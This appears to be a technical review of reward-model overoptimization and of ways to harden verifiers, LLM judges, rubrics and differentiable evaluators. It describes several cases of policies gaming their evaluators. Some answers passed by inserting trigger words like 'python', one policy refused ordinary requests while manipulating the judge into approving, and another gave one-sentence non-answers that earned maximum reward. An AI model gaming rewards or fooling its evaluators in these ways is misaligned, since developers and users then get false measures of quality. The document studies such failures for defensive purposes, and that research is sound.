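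This is surprising, because heads on one network share every error that the network itself makes, which leaves little individual error to remove. One possible explanation is the length of training. The researchers trained the three-headed model for one epoch and each separate model for three. Without a single-headed model trained for one epoch, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from having several heads. The curves support a milder decline over the range tested, but they don't establish a higher ceiling. (Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads on the grounds that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.)

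*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced weight averaging for reward models, with a simplified theory of how it differs from averaging scores. In this theory, if a fraction p of fine-tuning runs learn to use some feature of the text, the feature's influence is proportional to p when many models' scores are averaged and to p² when their weights are averaged. The p is squared because averaging weights weakens both the network's detection of the feature and the output layer's use of it. If one run in five learns a feature, averaging scores cuts its influence to 0.2 of its full value, and averaging weights cuts it to 0.04. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence either way.

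Weight averaging should therefore be especially good at removing individual errors and no better at removing shared ones. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the model with averaged weights memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on new summaries. They acknowledge that if each member relies heavily on length, the averaged model probably will too. The method also works only for models with the same pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

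In the RL runs, reward from a larger control model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Averaging two models gave higher control reward than either the best single model or a two-member ensemble, and averaging six gave more still, which supports the view that averaging raises the peak. A separate language-model judge also preferred a policy trained against the six-model average in 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single model.

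Going from six models to ten delayed the collapse but didn't improve peak performance. This is one of the clearest published cases of a hardening step that delayed the decline without producing a better policy. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the four extra models were individually less accurate, which would have offset the benefit of averaging more of them. They don't show that the two curves match after stretching, so the change may not be a pure delay. Still, a developer who looked only at when the collapse began would have counted it as progress.

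### Merging experts into one evaluator

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety inside one model. They copy some of its layers into eight parallel versions, called experts, and train them together. One expert handles every input, while a learned router sends each piece of text to two, four or six of the other seven. After training, they merge all eight into a single set of weights. The merged model scored a batch as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas a four-member ensemble took four times as long.

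PPO ran for 3,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01 and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward collapsed early under an ordinary reward model with 1.1 billion parameters. Under the merged models, gold reward peaked higher and then declined, but it ended well above where it did under the ordinary model. The merged models trained with four or six routed experts also generally had higher gold reward than a three-model weight average and than four-member ensembles using any of the three scoring rules.

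The curves support a higher peak, with some decline remaining. An independent judge, GPT-4.1 nano, was less favorable to the version with four routed experts. It preferred that version's policy to the mean ensemble's in 11.8% of comparisons and the ensemble's in 17.1%, with ties in the rest, even though the gold model had generally scored the merged version higher. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the evaluators, so some of the apparent gain may come from errors they share. The version with six routed experts did better with this judge, winning 22.0% of comparisons and losing 17.6%.

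The best weight for the always-active expert depended on whether the researchers compared peak or final gold reward. A weight of 0.75 produced the highest peak, followed by a decline, while a weight of 0.5 produced the highest gold reward at step 3,000, the end of the run. With six routed experts, gold reward under the merged model peaked and then fell, while under the unmerged model it was lower at first but generally kept rising to the end of the run. Because the unmerged model's peak lies beyond step 3,000, the experiment can't show whether merging raised the peak or only led to a lower one sooner.

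## What hardening does to verifiers, judges and rubrics used in training

Many recent training runs use a programmed check, a language-model judge or a rubric instead of a reward model trained on preferences. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of the errors these evaluators make and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, in line with the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*. The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can learn to produce. These make true reward level off too low or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at the start.

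The survey found much less evidence about hardening. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during RL, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Such experiments also usually measure optimization in training steps, so a peak's height is better evidence than its timing.

### Errors planted in an exact checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with an error-free checker and added one kind of error at a time. The task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, so they could compute the true reward exactly at every step. They trained two models for 500 steps with each checker, then tested them on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

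| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| A random half of right answers fail | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Right answers in one common format fail | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Answers within 100% of the right one pass | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Answers within 10% of the right one pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Anything containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
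| Anything containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5, though the run was too short to tell whether OLMo would have caught up. The exploitable errors lowered scores far more. The results had the same pattern in repeats of the main runs with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

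The two trigger words had different effects because models wrote different kinds of answers with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened their answers with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Soon nearly every answer passed, and learning stopped because the RL algorithm learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so they learned to stop doing arithmetic.

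To find out which errors cause a collapse, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time passing any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. Rewarding phrases associated with right answers generally led to a plateau. Rewarding phrases associated with wrong answers led to a collapse if they were common at the start, but did little harm if they were rare. One phrase associated with wrong answers appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. Another had almost the same association with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89% when it was rewarded.

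So making an exploit half as common may prevent a collapse. In the earlier model of rare exploits under best-of-n, it only delayed the collapse, because those exploits outscored every honest output. Here, a right answer earns the same reward as the exploit and can displace it during training.

### Partial repairs and trusted checks

Several of these experiments amount to partial hardening, and some of the repairs made little difference. Cutting the tolerance for approximate answers from 100% to 10% recovered only 2.3 of the 18.7 points lost by Qwen and 3.5 of the 42.7 lost by OLMo. Gains this small could be due to chance. With approximate answers allowed, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, which left the models little to learn from.

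Another repair halved the range of wrong answers that passed by accepting approximate answers on only one side of the correct one. This checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but final accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Making the exploit unreliable worked much better. When the checker passed "python" only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover around step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as fast as with a perfect checker. Right answers always passed, so they earned more reward on average than the exploit.

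Another experiment used the exact checker on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. When the faulty checker alone would have caused a plateau, an exact check every 10 steps was enough to turn it into a delay. When the faulty checker alone would have caused a collapse, occasional exact checks slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took an exact check every second step.

Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty checker passed all of these answers, it provided no training signal, and the policy could learn only from the exact checks, which explains the delay. Good final accuracy therefore doesn't show that the policy has stopped using the exploit.

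### Repairing ordinary programmed checks

Real answer checkers in mathematics mostly make the opposite error, rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi describe a repair called TinyV, which has a small language model recheck rejected answers. It sped up early learning and raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46, so within that training budget it did more than speed up training.

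Fixing false positives may not improve true reward if the policy isn't exploiting them. In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete test suites for Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps. More complete tests would have made the training score more accurate without changing the true-reward curve much.

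The opposite happened in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), by Helff and colleagues. Models had to work out a general rule in each logic puzzle, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. Training reward and true reward diverged at about step 250, as models listed labels instead of finding rules. With a structural check that closed this loophole, the gap stayed near zero. The small gap is good evidence that the exploit was gone, but only the true reward itself could show a higher peak.

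### Hardening a model judge

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, hardened a language-model judge with 30 billion parameters. They searched for short pieces of text that made judges approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. To test it, they trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the hardened one.

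Each run produced 8,000 answers. The original judge wrongly approved 655 of them on average, and the hardened judge 42. A few very bad runs raised the first average. The medians, which Gupta and Joshi report, were 168 and 40. Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, and none with the hardened judge did. On a set of easier school problems, hardening reduced collapses from three in ten runs to none.

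Most of the original judge's false positives were outputs that contained no answer. The policies had found this weakness on their own, and hardening almost eliminated it, even though the hardening data mostly targeted other exploits. This is encouraging because a developer can't list in advance everything a policy will try.

A short delay doesn't explain the result. With the original judge, the average run had passed 200 false positives by about step 200, so if hardening had only made this take up to two and a half times as long, it would still have happened within 500 steps. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether hardening improves the best attainable policy. By a rough automatic check, true accuracy averaged 15.4% with the original judge and 19.0% with the hardened one. If the original judge's five collapsed runs averaged 11.8% and its other five 19.0%, its overall average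 would be 15.4%, and hardening would have prevented collapses without improving the best attainable policy.

Gupta and Joshi note that text from a fresh search still fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The 31% rate came from a judge that wasn't used in the main training runs, and a policy won't necessarily find the weaknesses that a deliberate search can. When Li and colleagues trained the same small policy against an unhardened version of that judge, the policy never found the weakness and didn't collapse. A stronger policy might find it, so both the search and the training runs are needed.

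### Dropping rubric criteria at random

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they scored responses to separate benchmarks with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold standard.

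For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. To counter this, the researchers left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

Before the RL algorithm rescales the rewards, dropout keeps the average ranking of responses the same but adds noise, especially when a response's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points on one heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and about 0.9 for the second. Yang and colleagues suspect that this noise makes shortcuts harder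 to learn, though they don't treat this as established.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the highest gold score in 600 steps, and the second is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and questions | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
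| 4B, science | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

Averaged over the six rows, dropout at either rate raised the peak by about one point and the late average by about three. The medical peaks are nearly equal. Some science peaks rose by 2 or 3 points, but each is the best of about 30 noisy measurements from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that dropout raises the underlying peak.

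The decline became smaller in most cases but never disappeared. In the 8B science runs, all three policies peaked near step 200, whereas a pure delay would have moved the peak. By step 600, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout left the training reward on the full rubric almost unchanged, so slower optimization doesn't explain the smaller decline. To check whether the collapse was only postponed, the researchers extended the 8B runs with no dropout and 50% dropout to two full passes over the data, about 900 steps, and the gap between them remained.

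The size of the benefit is much less certain, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B model on medical questions with 50% dropout, where one run had a late average of 26.2, as in the table, but a second averaged only 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. This 3-point gap between runs of the same method is as large as any of the medical gains. The science gains of 5 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

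The best dropout rate is also unclear. In a wider test of the 8B model on medical questions, rates from 20% to 50% gave late averages between 28.5% and 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without dropout. A rate of 60% gave a lower late average, 27.7%. All the peaks were between 30.6% and 31.5%.

Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, so a shortcut can keep earning reward after one version is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and the stronger run did slightly better than dropping similar criteria together.

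### A stronger judge with an incomplete rubric

Dropout doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried a better judge instead in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models rechecked the judge's verdicts.

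Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't increase during training.

The medical policies also took HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The table gives their scores in percent.

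| Training step | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The stronger judge raised the peak on this benchmark rather than only delaying the decline, though there was only one run for each judge. The policy trained with it improved just as fast at first, was ahead by step 100 and had passed the other policy's peak score by step 200. Its own peak came later and was 10.5 points above the reference policy, about a third more than the 7.8-point gain with the weaker judge.

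It's unclear whether the stronger judge also changed the decline after the peak. With the weaker judge, the policy had lost 19% of its peak gain by step 450. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its own scores.) The stronger judge's curve looks flat at the end, but the run ended at only 1.3 times the step where it peaked. At about the same relative distance, the weaker judge's curve had lost only 2% of its gain. Both judges also made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a criterion when the response met only part of it. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many, but its curve could still decline with longer training.

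Using a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, three frontier models using the rubric preferred it to the reference policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the reference policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses had become nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, it gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

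The rubrics seem to have encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Less than 9% was for criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence that this imbalance contributed is only correlational.

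The apparent rise in the peak therefore depends on which gold standard is used. HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to content that should be present, so it shares some of the training rubrics' blind spots. One of the frontier judges, scoring without a rubric, rated the final medical policy 2.26 points below the reference policy after training with the weaker judge and 0.95 points below after training with the stronger one. By this measure, hardening more than halved the decline, but the final policy was still worse than the one it started from.

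Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate the peak without the panel. They have the policy write a response with the rubric in its context, then measure how much less probable that response becomes when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy rubrics without being given them. With the weaker judge, the gap was smallest partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but the measure relies on the same rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

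### When the policy fools the gold judge as well

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason in writing first. Both kinds were trained on judgments from GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the gold standard. The researchers then used RL to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

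Judges without reasoning ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally gave a later and higher peak in gold score, much as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. But the gold score fell badly by the end of training for judges of every size, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, and didn't decline. Based on the curves alone, hardening had raised the peak gold score and eliminated the decline.

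The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that led the judge to approve it. The researchers found this consistently in more than 100 outputs. The gold judge still gave high scores even after its instructions were rewritten to target this behavior. The late part of the rise in gold score was therefore a measurement failure. Some of the slow improvement before it may have been real, but the gold score can't show how much.

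A second judge, GPT-4.1, didn't reliably catch the problem either. It compares pairs of responses on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above several much stronger models, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses learned a related strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge are both OpenAI models, so they may share some weaknesses.

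The reasoning judges' accuracy doesn't explain why the gold score kept rising. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 for agreement with the gold judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 89.7 with rubrics written by the gold judge, yet the gold score still declined in training. The gold score also declined with reasoning judges that had never trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. One of these scored 86.0 for agreement, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had trained on that reasoning and with which the gold score rose.

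A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also acquire its weaknesses, so the same outputs fool both. Or the training may have removed enough of the smaller judge's own weaknesses that the policy could exploit only those the two judges share. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In both cases, the gold score stops falling because the two judges now make the same mistakes, and people found those mistakes only by reading the policy's outputs.

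## Evaluators whose gradients train the policy directly

The optimizers in the experiments so far used only the evaluator's scores. Some optimizers also use its gradient, which gives the direction of change to an output that would raise the score fastest and how steeply the score would rise. The evaluator then influences both the direction and the size of each step, so a hardened evaluator can delay the decline in true reward just by having smaller gradients.

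Developers train some image generators this way. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the reward's gradient back through all the steps to the model's parameters and got better results than with RL. The method needs an evaluator with a usable gradient. If the evaluator is a physics simulation, the developer may first have to train a differentiable approximation of it (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, 2024). That approximation can have exploitable errors of its own.

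Offline design works similarly. Researchers train a predictor on a fixed set of data from past experiments, such as protein sequences and their measured fluorescence. They then start from a good known design and repeatedly adjust it to raise the predicted score. There is no policy network, so the design takes the place of the policy's output.

### The same path at half speed

In plain gradient ascent, each step changes a design x by η∇f(x), where f is the evaluator's score, ∇f is its gradient and η is the step size. If hardening halves every gradient, the step becomes

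η × ½∇f(x) = (η/2) × ∇f(x),

which is the original step with half the step size. As long as the steps are small, the design follows the same path and takes twice as many steps to reach any point on it. Counted in steps, this is a pace-only change with c = 2.

Suppose a design is a single number x that starts at 0, the evaluator's score is x, and the true value is 2x − x². With gradient ascent on the score and a step size of 0.1, true value peaks at 1 after 10 steps and returns to 0 after 20. If hardening halves the score, the gradient also halves, and true value reaches the same peak of 1 at step 20. A researcher who compared the two evaluators at step 20 would report an improvement from 0 to 1, even though the hardened evaluator ranks all designs in the same order as the original.

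Any rescaling that keeps the ranking has the same effect on a single design, but the slowdown can vary along the path. For example, passing scores through a logistic curve makes the gradient about 38 times smaller at a score of 5 than at 0. Progress then nearly stops at high scores, where overoptimization usually occurs, so a plot against steps shows a plateau instead of a decline.

Smoothing usually does more than slow the optimizer, because it shrinks some gradients much more than others. If we average an evaluator's score over random changes to its input, ripples 20 times as wide as the typical change keep 95% of their height, while ripples only twice as wide keep less than 1%. Smoothing can therefore remove a narrow spike that a policy would exploit, but not a broad error such as a general preference for saturated colors.

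The choice of optimizer matters too. Adam, a common one, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so halving every gradient barely changes the updates. But when Adam trains an image generator, two equally large parameter updates can still change the images by very different amounts, because Adam only evens out the changes to the parameters.

### Measuring movement instead of steps

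The simplest control is a normalized step, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step moves the design equally far. In the example above, both evaluators would then give the same curve. But near a maximum of the evaluator's score, normalized steps overshoot and the design bounces back and forth.

Another control keeps the original steps and plots true value against path length, the total distance covered. For a single design, rescaling the evaluator's scores without changing their ranking leaves this curve unchanged. For a generator trained on many prompts, uneven rescaling also changes how much each prompt counts, so the curves may differ slightly.

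Path length keeps growing even when a design moves back and forth within the same area, so researchers should also record displacement, the straight-line distance from the starting point. For an image generator, they can compare the images it produces before and after training from the same prompts and starting noise. KL divergence serves the same purpose for policies with known output probabilities.

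### Curves from offline design

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) published early curves of true value against gradient steps in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. To harden a predictor, they repeatedly ran 50 steps of gradient ascent from the training designs throughout training, and taught the predictor to give lower scores to the resulting designs and higher scores to the original ones. They then used the trained predictor to improve good designs, again for 50 steps.

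True value reached a good level at some hand-picked number of steps with an ordinary predictor and soon fell, but with the hardened predictor it reached a higher level and stayed there. Averaged over seven tasks, including proteins, superconductors and robot bodies, the best of 128 final designs had a normalized value of 0.985 with the hardened predictor and 0.750 with the ordinary one.

Slower movement could explain part of the flat curve. The training limits the average rise in predicted score over 50 steps of ascent to τ. With step size η, a small step moves the design by η times the length of the gradient and raises the score by η times the square of that length. If T steps raise the score by at most τ on average, the average path can be no longer than √(ηTτ), whereas an ordinary predictor has no such limit. For a robot described by 60 numbers, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1,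 the study's settings give a limit of about 3.1. A typical design in the data is about 7.7 from the average design.

The median of the 128 final designs fits this account on some tasks. On one robot task, the median was 0.885 with the hardened predictor, almost the same as the best design in the training data (0.884), but had dropped to 0.509 with the ordinary predictor. On the superconductor task, the median was higher with the ordinary predictor (0.476) than with the hardened one (0.386), as we would expect if hardening had slowed the search and the ordinary predictor's curve hadn't yet fallen far.

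Two other results suggest that hardening does more than delay the decline. The best hardened designs beat the best training design on every task, so the search made progress. When Trabucco and colleagues varied the limit τ on two tasks, looser limits gave more stable curves, even though they allow longer paths. The curves are plotted against steps, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from a higher peak and how much from a slower search.

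Gradient size is an even more direct confound in Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), *RoMA*. Before each step, the researchers adjust the predictor to shrink its gradient at the current design, then use that gradient for the update. They use Adam, which cancels much of the change in size, but they also tie the step size to the predictor's output.

On a task that tunes the controller of a simulated hopping robot, the best of 128 designs scored 2,467 with Yu and colleagues' method and 1,051 with ordinary gradient ascent. The best training design scored 1,362, so ordinary ascent ended below its starting level. When Yu and colleagues extended the runs of their method from 300 to 500 steps, performance stayed stable on all six tasks. This is useful evidence that the method doesn't just delay the decline briefly, but performance would also stay stable if the designs had almost stopped changing.

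*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) limits a different gradient, that of the average prediction with respect to the predictor's parameters. Adding this limit to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%. In a linear predictor with score wx, the gradient with respect to the parameter w is x and the gradient with respect to the design x is w, so limiting one needn't affect the other. With two layers and a score of abx, the parameter gradients are bx and ax, and the design gradient is ab. Shrinking a and b then shrinks all three, so this method can slow the search as well.

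*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports that the most common search method is still gradient ascent on a predictor that doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, and it recommends taking uncertainty into account. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists many newer ways to harden a predictor, including training it to rank designs instead of predicting their values. A ranking predictor's scores may not be on the same scale as the true values, which makes a comparison at equal steps even less meaningful.

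### Curves from image generators

Studies of image generators usually train on one reward model and use others as the gold standard. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots scores on the other reward models against the training reward, which avoids the problem with step counts. Some of the curves come from AlignProp, which trains the generator directly on the reward's gradient. But the study compares training methods rather than evaluators, so it doesn't show how hardening an evaluator affects the results.

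*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) plots image fidelity against the training reward at checkpoints from 1,000 to 5,000 steps. For one generator, the researchers lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁸ to limit overoptimization. A lower learning rate mainly slows training, so it can appear to reduce overoptimization at a fixed number of steps even if the peak of true reward is no higher.

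*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports the most detailed numbers on a hardened evaluator. The researchers approximate the lowest score among an image's neighbors by moving the image a short distance against the gradient and scoring the result. They also slightly perturb the generator's parameters, so the full method changes the optimizer as well as the evaluator.

In one run with an ordinary reward model, they measured sharpness, the drop in score that a small worst-case change to the image causes. It had a correlation of −0.80 with scores from one independent reward model, PickScore, and −0.67 with another, ImageReward. For small changes, sharpness is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient. Plain gradient steps would therefore tend to get longer as image quality fell, which would make the decline look steeper against steps than against distance. (The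 study used a variant of Adam, which would reduce this effect.)

The table compares generators trained with AlignProp on the ordinary reward and with the full method.

| Generator | Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary reward | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| Full method | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

After the same number of iterations, the training reward was much higher with hardening than without it, whereas it should have been lower if hardening had only slowed training. The reward was also at least slightly higher with each of the other three training methods tested on this generator. Flattening the reward alone still gave a training reward of 30.98 and a PickScore of 21.22. But perturbing the generator's parameters alone gave slightly higher scores, 31.56 and 21.43, so a change to the optimizer could account for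 most of the full method's gain.

The study also measured how far each run moved from the original generator, using FID, a standard distance between sets of images. With the ReFL training method, the hardened run ended closer to the original generator than the ordinary run did (48.7 against 76.4). The hardened run's better scores could mean only that the ordinary run had gone further past its peak. With another method, DRTune, the hardened run ended slightly further away (92.9 against 88.8), and hardening improved both independent scores on every generator tested. This suggests higher quality at a similar distance. But each run was measured at only one point, which isn't enough to locate a peak, and the independent reward models may share errors with the training reward. A human comparison with 17 annotators supported hardening, but the researchers consider it too small to be conclusive.

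There is fairly good evidence that flattening does more than slow training, but no published curve in this setting distinguishes a higher peak of true reward from slower training. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) still describes using reward gradients without overoptimization as "an open problem".

### Searching without the gradient

Even at equal distances, the comparison is unfair if hardening has made the gradient point the wrong way. This problem first appeared in research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to an image, usually by following the gradient, until the classifier mislabels it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defenses against such attacks and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise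 useless to the attacker. The classifiers still made the errors, and attacks designed to get around the bad gradients defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists warning signs that a defense only hides its gradients. One is that random sampling, or an attack that doesn't use gradients, succeeds where a gradient attack fails. The same test works for a hardened evaluator. Suppose a developer rounds an evaluator's scores to the nearest tenth. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent never starts and true reward never declines. Best-of-n still selects nearly the same outputs as it did before the rounding, including the bad ones.

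To run the check, a researcher draws one pool of outputs, applies best-of-n to it with the original evaluator and again with the hardened one, and compares how true value changes with n. If both evaluators select outputs with the same failure, hardening has made the error harder to find by following gradients but has not removed it.

A good result on a pool of samples is less conclusive than a bad one, because gradient ascent can create pixel patterns that no practical pool would contain. It therefore helps to use the hardened evaluator to score the exploits that gradient ascent found with the original one. If they still outscore honest outputs, the error remains. The researcher can also run RL, which needs only the evaluator's scores.

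The problem still comes up in new work. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), image classifiers trained with RL kept 56% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, compared with about 5% for classifiers trained in the usual way. Under a stronger attack that adapts as it goes, the two were almost equal, at 16.7% and 15.4%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing all of Athalye's tests doesn't prove robustness either, because the tests don't detect every kind of misleading gradient.

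### A reward model that resisted gradient attacks

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar mismatch between gradient attacks and RL in language models. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In the gradient attack, they took eight flawed solutions to competition math problems and searched for up to 100 added tokens that would raise the score.

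The attack raised the average score given by Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same text worked on new problems. It raised the average from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model only from 0.29 to 0.35. The average from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell from 0.66 to 0.44, so this model appeared to resist the attack entirely.

The researchers then trained a small policy with RL, using only the Qwen reward model's scores as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence, which promised to solve the problem step by step. The reward model scores each step for errors and gives a solution the score of its worst step, so a response with no mathematics could receive the maximum reward because it contained no wrong step.

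Gupta and Joshi cite this result as evidence that tests on fixed outputs don't predict how a verifier will hold up in training. The gradients weren't necessarily misleading, because the attack could only add text before the flawed solution, while the policy could replace the whole solution. The attack may also have been weak, since it ended with a lower score than adding no text. A gradient-free search over the same added text would help distinguish these explanations.

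The experiment shows that resistance to a gradient attack is poor evidence of safety in RL, but it doesn't show whether hardening raises the peak of true reward. Tiwari and colleagues compared existing reward models rather than the same model before and after hardening. The policy was also too weak for these problems. Its accuracy never rose above about 4%, even with the Skywork reward model, so there was almost no peak to measure.
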